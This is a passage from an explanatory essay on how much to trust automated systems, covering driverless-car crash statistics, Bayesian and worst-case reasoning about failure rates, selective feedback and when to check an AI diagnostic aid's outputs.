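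The billions of miles in their table are necessary only for a small improvement. Suppose a driverless fleet's true death rate is 80% below the national human rate. A record of 578 million miles with no more than two deaths would put the 95% upper bound at or below the human rate, and this fleet would have an 87% chance of achieving it. Waymo had already reached more than 4 million miles a week in an earlier update, so it could get there about 18 months after June 2026. (A fair test would need a death rate for human drivers on the same kinds of streets, because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads.)

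The injury data could support a conclusion about deaths sooner if the same fraction of injury crashes were fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. That is a big assumption, since a computer may avoid ordinary collisions but occasionally make a disastrous mistake that no person would make. The large fall in serious injuries makes this possibility less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders often can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often the cars crash.

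### The most pessimistic defensible conclusion

Calculations like Kalra and Paddock's use only a car's driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Its author and colleagues therefore asked how much the driving adds to what an assessor could already claim.

An assessor may be able to justify only part of a prior. For example, her evidence about a car's design might justify being 90% sure that the car meets its safety goal, but give her no reason to spread the other 10% over the worse failure rates in any particular way. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor uses it to find the most pessimistic conclusion supported by any prior consistent with the part she can justify.

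Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths shows how the method works. Suppose the goal is a tenth of the human rate, or 0.109 deaths per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets it. She wants to be 95% sure that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, because a clean record would count more strongly in favour of a car that was even safer. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because an unsafe car is hardest to rule out when it is only slightly too dangerous. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1. After n hundred million miles without a death, they are

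9 × e^((1.09 − 0.109)n)

She needs about 76 million miles to reach odds of 19 to 1, a little over a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If she had started out only 50% sure, she would have needed 300 million miles, and if 10% sure, 524 million.

The method can also give a pessimistic probability of failure for the next case, which is what the user of the diagnostic aid needs. Suppose she is 90% sure that the aid errs in at most 0.5% of cases. Before she checks any cases, the most pessimistic assumption is that the aid always errs if its error rate is above 0.5%, which makes the probability of an error 10.45%. A single clean check would rule out an aid that always errs. After eight clean checks, the most pessimistic probability is below 1%, and she can accept the next diagnosis. If she had been only 50% sure, she would have needed 55 clean checks.

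These results still depend on the 90%, and the method provides no way to check whether that figure is justified. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for development methods, an assessor who started with a uniform prior could justify it only if eight earlier products had all met the goal. Few car makers could show that even one had, because doing so would take so many miles. The method also assumes that the miles are independent, that they resemble the miles to come, and that the car stays the same.

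### Which failure rate?

A system's failure rate depends on how you describe the cases it handles. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so its reliability depends on how often those combinations arise. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from a test in another.

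The average error rate can therefore change even if the system doesn't. The aid described earlier was wrong in 0.5% of ordinary cases and 8% of unusual ones. If unusual cases grow from 10% to 20% of a hospital's caseload, the aid's overall error rate rises from 1.25% to 2%.

A second aid may also give less protection than it seems to. If two aids both have these failure rates and err independently within each kind of case, they will both be wrong on the same case about 0.066% of the time, which is four times the figure given by multiplying their overall rates. Butler and Finelli object to this multiplication when engineers use it to claim extreme reliability for several versions of a program, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently.

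Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the relevant error rate the *reference class problem*. Suppose a diagnostic aid has been wrong in 10 of 1,000 checked cases overall, in 4 of 100 involving children, and in 1 of 400 from a new scanner. The next patient is a child on the new scanner. The user should check the diagnosis if she goes by the 4% rate for children, but accept it if she goes by the 0.25% rate for the new scanner.

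Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But if only six of the earlier cases were children on the new scanner, and the aid was right each time, the upper bound for that class is 39%, which is too high to be useful. She could instead assume that the two effects multiply. Children have four times the overall failure rate and the new scanner has a quarter of it, which gives 1% for this patient, exactly at the threshold. Six cases are far too few to test that assumption, so she would need a medical or technical reason to believe it.

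Waymo's safety record also depends on where its cars drive and which crashes are counted. Its cars have between 65% (Los Angeles) and 90% (San Francisco) fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the range is mainly due to differences in the human rates. For rear-end collisions, the reduction is only 48%. Analysts object that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Someone deciding whether to trust the first driverless taxi in a snowstorm therefore has almost no local evidence, compared with 92 million miles for a passenger in Phoenix.

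### When the system changes

A repair meant to improve software can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a repair could make the system. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. To be as confident after a repair as before the last failure, an assessor needs to see the new version run for a long time without failing.

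Improving a system's accuracy can make it harder to use. Suppose the old aid is wrong in 5% of cases, all of them in the unusual tenth. The user checks those cases and accepts the rest, losing 0.1 units per case on average. An update then lowers the overall failure rate to 3%, with 2 percentage points in unusual cases and 1 in ordinary ones. If she keeps her old policy, her average loss rises to 1.1 units. If she learns what has changed, her best response is to check everything, at a loss of 1 unit. Her loss is about ten times what it was with the less accurate aid because she can no longer catch every failure by checking only the unusual cases.

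Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make people perform worse with it, if the new version errs where they have learned to trust the old one. They measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility could be as high as 99%, and the few new errors could still do a lot of harm because they occur where people trust the system. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for new errors, though this can reduce its overall accuracy. Yan and colleagues called these errors *negative flips* in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) and developed ways to reduce them in image classifiers.

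Frequent updates also divide a long record into short ones. Waymo assesses each software release before using it on the road, so its 271.3 million miles combine several versions. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week and received a major update every eight weeks, each version would cover 32 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes in that distance, so a large rise or fall in injury crashes would be obvious. But at the national rate they would cause only about a third of a death, so no version would last long enough for anyone to measure its death rate, and researchers would have to use data from earlier versions to estimate it.

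### Discounting old evidence and detecting change

Insurers use *credibility theory* to decide how much weight to give a client's own record. They average it with the record of a wider group, and the client's record gets more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this idea to automated vehicles whose driving conditions change.

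A user who suspects gradual change can discount old cases more simply. Each time she checks a diagnosis, she multiplies the weight of every earlier one by some number below 1. With 0.98, her record never counts for more than 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50, cases. With a uniform prior, her estimate of the failure rate then never falls below 1.9%, so she would keep checking even a perfect aid forever. With 0.995, the limit is 200 cases, and she could accept after 135 clean checks instead of 99. Discounting also reduces the weight of past errors. At 0.98, an error 100 checks ago counts only 13% as much as a new one, so the method may be dangerous if failures are rare but the aid hasn't changed.

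Alternatively, she can give all her cases full weight until something suggests that the aid has changed. A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever an error comes within 20 checked cases of the previous one. If the aid's failure rate stays at 0.5%, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 2,300 checks. If the rate jumps to 5%, the rule takes about 51 checks on average to detect it. Requiring the second error within 5 checks instead of 20 reduces false alarms to about one in 8,300 checks, but increases the average detection time to about 108 checks.

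Neither rule is much use for very rare failures. If an aircraft system deteriorated from one failure per billion hours to one per ten million, a single copy would still usually run for centuries without failing. Engineers can watch for more frequent warning signs, such as minor faults or unusual inputs, but they need evidence that these signs are connected to the rare failures.

The delays also count only checked cases. If the user checks one diagnosis in ten, 51 checks take about 510 diagnoses. She accepts about 460 of these unchecked, and at a failure rate of 5%, about 23 of those are wrong, for a loss of 2,300 units. Checking more often would reveal the change sooner, but she would also have to make the extra checks throughout the time when nothing had changed.

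## Checking a system in order to learn its failure rate

A user who accepts a diagnostic aid's answer without checking it may never find out whether it was right. If the patient gets worse months later, perhaps nobody will connect this with the aid. Errors then come to light only in the cases that someone checks, which is called *selective feedback*. In some other tasks, errors become obvious without any checking. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a closed road discovers the error however much she trusted the app, so experience corrects her trust even if she never tests it.

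Under selective feedback, too little trust is easier to correct than too much. A user who distrusts a reliable aid checks its diagnoses and finds reason to trust it more, while a user who trusts an aid too much accepts its diagnoses without checking and gets no evidence that could correct her. The reverse holds if distrust leads a person to switch a system off, because she can't discover that it is reliable without seeing its output. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

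### Learned carelessness

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey included a loop of this kind in their model of complacency. An operator pays a little less attention to a reliable system, and usually nothing bad happens. This makes her more inclined to neglect the system, so she pays even less attention. They liken this process to what other psychologists had called *learned carelessness*. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but she becomes less likely to notice one as the process continues.

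It can be reasonable to check less as clean results accumulate, but it is a mistake to count unchecked cases as successes. Suppose a user has received 500 diagnoses, checked 50 of them and found no errors. With a uniform prior, she should estimate the failure rate at 1.92% and check the next diagnosis. If she counts the other 450 as correct because she heard no complaints, her estimate falls to 0.2% and she accepts the next diagnosis without checking it.

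People check a system less when they trust it, so high trust can slow the learning that would lower it. This effect is weaker if feedback arrives whether or not anyone checks. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models people who judge claims with an AI assistant and then always see a correct explanation. The more reliable the assistant seems, the less they check its verdicts. But every explanation shows whether the verdict was right, so an assistant that began to make errors would soon seem less reliable, and people would check more. Trattner has only simulated the model.

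### Experiments with missing feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who always received feedback with people who never did. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer.

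In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% gave up their own correct answer to this question if the assistant had been right on the first four, and 21% did so if it had been wrong on all four. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, so four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on their reliance.

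In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 participants rated the assistant that was always wrong as making errors more often than the one that was always right, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that they had noticed something was wrong. Yet it persuaded 89% of them on the last question, compared with 90% for the good assistant. The students were least sure of their answers to that question, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the assistant's arguments.

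*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports a similar contrast among people choosing between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them. In a task about dates, participants chose the accurate adviser about half the time without feedback and 83% of the time with it. Each group had only about 30 people, but the difference was large.

In these experiments, participants' choices didn't affect how much feedback they got. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, let people choose what to learn about. Participants repeatedly drew balls from two bags with the same mix of colours, and saw only the ball they drew. Beforehand, the computer made 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, to give the false impression that one was better. In a 2020 study by Harris and colleagues, people who won points on three draws in four tended to stick with their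 favourite bag and keep the false impression, while people who won on only one draw in four tried both and corrected it.

Vanlooy and colleagues did not find this lasting bias among 300 people who could win points but not lose them. They did find it in a second experiment, where the outcomes were a loss or nothing. So choosing what to sample can preserve a mistaken belief, but it doesn't always. The result for losses may be more relevant to automation, since an operator who monitors for failures is also trying to avoid a bad outcome.

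### The second benefit of a check

A check can catch an error in the present case and improve decisions about later ones. The rule of checking when the expected failure rate is above 1% is based only on the first benefit. Decision theorists call the second benefit the *value of information*, or how much knowing a result lowers the expected loss from later decisions.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the aid is good, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with a failure rate of 5%. The mean failure rate is 0.59%, so if she will never use the aid again, she should accept the next diagnosis without checking it. Checking would lose her 1 unit and save 0.59 units on average, for a net loss of 0.41 units.

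If she will use the aid again, the result of the check may change how she handles later cases. The check has a 0.59% chance of finding an error, and the possibility that the aid is bad accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that. Finding an error therefore raises the probability that the aid is bad to 0.5/0.59, or about 85%, and the expected failure rate to about 4.25%. From then on, checking a case saves her about 3.25 units on average compared with accepting it. If the check finds no error, she accepts later cases, as she would have done without checking.

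Before she makes the check, its value for each later case is 0.59% × 3.25, or about 0.019 units. If at least 22 cases remain, the total exceeds 0.41 units and the check is worth making, even though it has a more than 99% chance of finding nothing.

A test whose result can't change any decision can't reduce later losses, however much it reveals about the failure rate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) calculated the exact value of testing a partner in scenarios with three successive decisions, and gave the scenarios to seven language models. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to test nobody. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later losses by only 0.046. The models bought 108 needless tests in all, 61 of which could not have reduced later losses at all.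 Some models also skipped tests that were worth their price, so their choices did not simply reflect a general preference for caution.

### Bandits and apple tasting

Mathematicians study a similar choice in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines can exploit the one that has paid best so far, or explore another that might be better. She sees the payout of whichever machine she plays, so she keeps learning about her favourite while she exploits it. But the user of the aid learns nothing while she accepts its diagnoses. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) explains that both situations are special cases of *partial monitoring*, the general theory of decisions in which people see only part of what happened.

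A user who can learn whether a system's diagnosis is correct only by checking it faces a problem called *apple tasting*. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a person sorting apples who tastes each one he is about to discard but learns nothing about those he sends to market. Similarly, the user doesn't learn whether a diagnosis she accepts without checking was right. She can make two kinds of mistake, checking a correct diagnosis and accepting a wrong one, but she discovers only the first.

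Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe a result that Helmbold and colleagues proved in 2000. It assumes that some rule among those the learner considers separates right from wrong diagnoses perfectly. Suppose that a learner who follows a fixed method, and is told the truth after every case, would make at most M₊ needless checks and accept at most M₋ errors. Then a learner who chooses partly at random, and discovers the truth only when she checks, can keep her expected number of mistakes over T cases to at most

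M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a vast number of recognisable kinds of case, and the aid is always wrong on one kind and always right on the others. With full feedback, the user would accept one error and then know what to check. With selective feedback, she can check each of T cases at random with probability p. She then makes up to pT needless checks, and accepts about 1/p errors before a check catches one. The sum of these is lowest when p = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over 10,000 cases, the best rate is 1%, and she could make up to 200 mistakes, counting both needless checks and accepted errors, instead of one.

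Raman and colleagues show that in this case no method can make the number of mistakes grow more slowly than √T. They also find that when no rule is perfect, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes, compared with the best available rule, still grows roughly as √T. The number of extra mistakes per case therefore shrinks towards zero as she gains experience, but only if she keeps making some random checks.

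In these results, both kinds of mistake count equally. If a needless check loses 1 unit and an accepted error loses 100, then in the simple case she minimises pT + 100/p by checking 10% of the 10,000 cases. This is also a plan for the worst case, so a user with good reason to trust the aid can check less.

### When to check

The user with the 90% prior should check early, because an early result can inform more decisions. Suppose she checks a fixed number of cases at the start. If she finds no error, she accepts all the rest, and if she finds one, she checks everything from then on. The best number of initial checks depends on how many cases she will have in total.

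| Total cases | Best number of initial checks | Expected loss with this plan | Expected loss from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| 200 | 28 | 81 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 297 | 590 |

If she instead spread her 50 checks evenly over the 1,000 cases, her expected loss would be about 383 units, because she would usually take much longer to discover a bad aid. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) analyses a design like the one that puts all the checks first, with a fixed number of audits followed by a commitment to whatever then looks best.

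Each clean result makes the next check less valuable. After 20 clean checks, one more is worth making only if at least 103 cases remain, and after 50, only if about 960 do. After 64, a single error would no longer raise the user's expected failure rate above 1%, so one further check can't change what she does, although a longer series might, because it could turn up two errors. For the same reason, a user who found an error on her first check has reason to start accepting again after 64 clean results.

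All of this assumes that the aid stays the same. After a major update, she should go back to heavy checking. For changes that nobody announces, she needs some checks all the time. Suppose a good aid turns bad without warning once in 10,000 cases on average, and she checks a random fraction r of its diagnoses. While the aid is good, each check has a net cost of 0.9 units. Once it is bad, it takes an average of 20/r cases to catch an error, and each unchecked case loses 4 units more than a check would. Her extra loss per case is therefore about

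0.9r + 80/(10,000r)

which is lowest when r is about 9%. (This leaves out the extra checking that an occasional error by a good aid would prompt.) As with the best interval between checks on a running system, the answer varies only with the square root of the rate.

A user who can tell doubtful cases from safe ones will want to check mostly the doubtful ones, but those checks don't show how often the aid fails on the rest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding random spot checks. Each AI output has a confidence score, and an auditor reviews every output that scores below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the others. If γ is 5%, an error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors among the high-scoring outputs, so it raises the threshold a lot. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

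The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target, α. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of unreviewed errors, divided by the expected total number of errors n, differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n

where η sets the size of the adjustments. The proof makes no assumption about how errors arise, so it holds even if the system changes over time. It does assume that a review always finds the error.

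The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With η = 0.1 and γ = 5%, the bound is 30/n, so it takes 3,000 errors to guarantee a share within one percentage point of the target. An aid that is wrong in 0.5% of cases would take about 600,000 cases to make that many errors. The target is also a share of errors, so if the aid starts making ten times as many errors, the rule can let through ten times as many. A user who knows the costs would then want to tighten the target.

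### Where learning by checking breaks down

Imperfect checks catch fewer errors and are less likely to reveal a bad aid, and the later checks they might prompt would also save less. If the user in the example misses half of the aid's errors when she checks, a single check is worth making only if at least 213 cases remain, instead of 22. If her checks share the system's fault, as the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* did, they increase her confidence without providing any evidence.

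Long outputs make partial checks tempting. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker who samples some of the claims in an AI-generated document and passes the document if none of the sampled claims is false. Suppose a reliable document has no false claims and an unreliable one has 2 among 100. A checker who samples 10 claims will pass the unreliable document 81% of the time. If she was 90% sure beforehand that the document was reliable, a pass should raise her confidence only to about 92%.

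The user may also not know how many cases remain. She can still decide whether to make a single check by using the average number, because the check's value is proportional to the number of later cases. A 10% chance of 300 more cases, an average of 30, is enough to justify the check even if she will otherwise never use the aid again. The check's value also depends on who else can use the result. Ten doctors with ten cases left each would all be right to skip the check if they kept their findings to themselves, but if they share them, the first check can inform 99 later decisions.

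If errors are harmful enough, learning the failure rate may have no value. With a loss of 10,000 units for an accepted error, the user should accept a diagnosis unchecked only if the failure rate is below 0.01%. Both the good aid and the bad one fail more often than that, so she should check every diagnosis whichever aid she has.

Systems are more troubling when nobody can check their output before it takes effect. A doctor who checks an aid's diagnosis to learn how often the aid fails also protects her patient. But a driver can't check an automatic emergency brake's decisions before it acts, so in ordinary use she learns about its failures only by being exposed to them.

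## Choosing when no prior is agreed

Each clean check narrows the range of failure rates that fit a user's record, but she often has to decide before the range is narrow enough to show which option is better. After 50 clean checks of the diagnostic aid, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate θ is 5.8%. Suppose she assumes that θ lies between 0 and 5.8%, but there is no agreed way to spread probability over that range. Checking the next diagnosis loses her 1 unit, while accepting it loses her between 0 and 5.8 units on average, depending on θ. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules lead to different choices here.

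### Choosing a prior anyway

The statistician Leonard Savage thought that a user with no agreed prior should use one that expresses her own opinion and choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) argues for this from conditions that consistent choices should meet. One is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, and another is the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. Anyone whose choices meet all of Savage's conditions acts as if she had a single prior, so a user who refuses to pick one will either act as if she had one anyway or make inconsistent choices.

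The main objection is that the user may have no opinion precise enough to use. Savage raised this difficulty himself. His theory implies that he could state his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, and he plainly couldn't. The imprecision matters to the user because the Jeffreys and uniform priors lead to opposite decisions after 50 clean checks.

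Assigning a probability to each prior doesn't help, because the average of two priors is another prior. If she started with equal confidence in these two, her estimate after 50 clean checks would be about 1.17%, so she should check. But a colleague could ask why she had given them equal weight.

### Preparing for the worst case

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) recommends a rule for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. The rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (Wald worked with losses, so he called it minimax.) The user's worst average loss is 5.8 units if she accepts and 1 unit if she checks, so she should check. The rule is attractive because it guarantees that she will lose no more than 1 unit per case on average, whatever the failure rate is. She can offer that guarantee even to someone who disagrees with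 her about the failure rate.

Wald also showed that, under general conditions, the rule's choice is the best one for somebody with a *least favourable* prior, meaning one that makes her prospects as bad as possible. In this example, any distribution over the range with a mean of 1% or more is least favourable. A user who follows the rule acts as if she believed in such a distribution, whether or not she does.

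Savage's objection to maximin concerns a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it would lose him 1 unit. Using it would gain him 1 unit if it is sound and lose him 10 if it isn't. No amount of testing can guarantee that he won't lose more than 1 unit by using the ladder, so under maximin he must replace it whatever the tests show.

The same thing happens with the aid if the user chooses her policy before she sees the record and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as possible. Suppose she will see 50 results and then accept the next diagnosis if they are all clean, and check it otherwise. Her average loss on that diagnosis is

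1 + (1 − θ)^50 × (100θ − 1)

which is more than 1 whenever θ is above 1%. If she always checks, she never loses more than 1. Maximin would therefore have her check after 50 clean results, and by the same argument after a million. Lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre, quote a 1951 paper in which Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic".

### Limiting regret

Savage proposed comparing each loss with the smallest loss possible in the circumstances. The difference is now usually called *regret*. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

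If the user accepts and θ is 5.8%, she loses 5.8 units when checking would have lost her 1, so her regret is 4.8. If she checks and the aid never fails, her regret is 1. If she has to treat every case alike, she should therefore check, as maximin also recommends. But suppose she can check a random fraction p of the diagnoses. Her regret is then p if θ is 0, and 4.8(1 − p) if θ is 5.8%. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

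p = 4.8/(4.8 + 1) ≈ 83%

Her greatest possible regret falls from 1 unit to about 0.83. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula and explains that the rule always randomises between two options when the evidence doesn't settle which is better. The economist Charles Manski studied the same idea for a planner who can divide a population between two treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that dividing the population is appealing because, although the planner makes both kinds of mistake, neither can be as large as it would be if everyone received the same treatment.

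When a user doesn't know the automation's failure rate, θ, her only reason to mix relying on it with doing the task herself is to protect against being badly wrong. If she knew θ, she would gain nothing by mixing.

Savage defended the rule by arguing that a person who follows it can tell a critic the most she could lose, while the critic's alternative might lead to a far larger loss. He thought this persuasive only when the rule's maximum regret is small compared with the possible regret from other serious options. Here the rule's maximum is 0.83. That is far below the 4.8 for accepting everything, so there is a decent argument against doing that. It is only slightly below the 1 for checking everything, so the argument against that option is rather weak.

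Minimax regret also takes no account of opinions that people actually hold. Savage imagined someone in the early 1950s who was offered an even-money bet that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, she should flip a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone would have thought it a bad one.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option nobody chooses can change the option chosen under the rule. Suppose the user could also let the aid order treatment automatically, which would save 5 units of staff time per case but make each error cost 400 units instead of 100. If the aid never failed, her regret would be 6 units for checking and 5 for accepting. If θ were 5.8%, her regret would be 4.8 units for accepting and 17.2 for automatic treatment. If she has to treat every case alike, accepting now has the smallest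 maximum regret, whereas checking did before the automatic option was added.

Savage replied that the rule was meant only as a rough guide for cases where judgements of probability are too vague to use, not as a way to identify the best option. By the 1972 edition he no longer trusted it even as a rough guide, and the preface lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

### A compromise between colleagues

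Savage also interpreted the rule as a way for a group that must act together, such as a jury, to choose when its members agree on how bad each outcome would be but disagree on the probabilities. Each member's regret is how much worse she expects the group's choice to be than her own favourite, and the group chooses the option that makes the largest regret among its members as small as possible.

Suppose three doctors share the aid. The first holds the uniform prior, the second the Jeffreys prior, and the third the prior with even odds that the aid is perfect. After 50 clean checks, the first expects to lose 0.92 units more per case by accepting than by checking, the second expects nearly the same loss either way, and the third expects to lose 0.96 units more by checking than by accepting. If they check a random 49% of cases, each expects to lose at most about 0.47 units more per case than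 under the policy she prefers.

This might be an acceptable settlement among three people, but Savage admitted that the rule is undemocratic. If 99 doctors held the uniform prior and one held the even-odds prior, the answer would still be 49%. Members of the group could also gain by exaggerating their opinions.

### Using a set of priors

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn often don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single prior fits these preferences, since it would have to make both black and red less than 50% likely in the second urn.

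Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information about the second urn to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the chance of black could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour in the second urn is worth $40, compared with $50 in the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, *uncertainty aversion*, says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who flips a fair coin to choose her colour in the second urn has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of what the urn contains.

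The advantage of this approach is that the user can put in exactly as much opinion as she has. If her set consists of the doctors' three priors, the least favourable estimate after 50 clean checks is 1.92%, so she should check. If she has good reason to exclude the uniform prior, the least favourable estimate is 0.98%, and she should accept. If she excludes nothing and allows every distribution between 0 and 5.8%, she is back to maximin. (Conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars likewise looks for the worst prior consistent with what an assessor can justify.)

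Her decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic prior she includes, however implausible she finds it, and the theorem doesn't specify which priors to include. The preferences in Ellsberg's experiment also violate the sure-thing principle. People who find that principle compelling will think the rule describes a common mistake.

### How the range was drawn

The 83% figure came from a range whose upper end, 5.8%, depends on the convention of using 95% confidence. Other conventions lead to quite different advice from the same 50 clean checks.

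| Confidence level | Upper end of the range | Share of cases to check under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 27% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 68% |
| 95% | 5.8% | 83% |
| 99% | 8.8% | 89% |

Under maximin, she would check everything at all of these confidence levels, and accept everything at a level below about 40%. *Certified Decisions* (2025) describes a problem in which acting as if a confidence interval were the true range gives the same decision at every level, but the user's decision depends on the level she chooses. She also has to judge whether her cases were independent. If the 50 cases amounted to only ten independent results, the upper end of the interval is 26%, and she would check 96% of cases under minimax regret.

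She could avoid confidence levels by choosing a policy before she sees the record. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) distinguishes this approach from plugging in an estimated range. If she will see 50 results and allows every failure rate from 0 to 1, the policy with the smallest possible regret is to check the next diagnosis after any error and to accept it with a probability of about 70% after a clean record. With the plugged-in range, she would accept only 17% of the time after a clean record. The probabilities differ because the advance calculation accounts for how seldom a bad aid produces a clean record, whereas using the plugged-in range means taking a 5.8% failure rate as seriously as any other.

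*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) discusses Giovanni Parmigiani's suggestion that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore extensive information. It doesn't do so here, but planning for every possible rate can still give strange results. Savage examined the minimax estimate of an unknown proportion with squared error as the penalty. After 50 clean checks, this estimate is 6.2%, which is higher than the 95% upper bound. The rule guards against failure rates near one half, where estimates are least precise, although hardly anyone would expect a diagnostic aid to be that bad. A user who leaves out the prior therefore still has to make a judgement about the evidence when choosing a range, a set of priors or when to calculate.

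### Judging a user after a failure

Suppose a user checks 100 randomly chosen diagnoses from an aid, finds no errors and starts accepting its diagnoses without checking them. The first one she accepts is wrong, and the error harms the patient. The hospital then tests the aid on thousands of cases and finds that its failure rate, θ, is 2%.

She trusted the aid too much by the objective standard, and accepting its diagnosis was misuse, because accepting lost 2 units on average and checking would have lost 1. But she did nothing wrong by the evidential standard, because even with a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate after her checks was 0.98%, just low enough to accept the diagnosis.

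A designer who wants to know whether people can use the aid safely needs the objective standard. If 1,000 users followed this policy, about 133 would find no errors in their 100 checks and begin accepting diagnoses they ought to check. Their patients would be worse off even though none of these users had been careless, so the designer should improve the aid or tell users its failure rate. Matching trust to reliability may not be enough. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people an AI's confidence in each prediction could improve their calibration, but that better decisions may also require people to know something the AI doesn't. Designers also usually have to compare trust with an estimate of the system's reliability, as in *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that estimates the machine's trustworthiness while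 it runs.

The evidential standard is better for deciding whether the user acted reasonably. Holding her to the 2% figure would mean blaming her for not knowing something nobody knew. The objective standard can also be too lenient, since under it, someone who relies on a good aid without ever having checked it counts as acting reasonably.

The evidential standard is harder to apply when reasonable priors disagree. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in a set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result across those priors is at least as good as the alternative's worst. "Objective" here refers to agreement among priors, not to the system's actual failure rate. With fewer than 9 clean checks, all three doctors' priors favour checking, so an investigator who regarded these as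 the only reasonable priors could fault anyone who accepted. From 99 clean checks onwards, all three favour accepting, and nobody could fairly fault a user for doing so. Between those two points, it seems right to ask the user what supported her prior, such as a test report or knowledge of the aid's design.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right target

Both standards assume that a system has a failure rate that trust should match. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption often fails, and that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool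 about the distance, but she may still have decided badly, because it might have been better to wait for the fog to clear.

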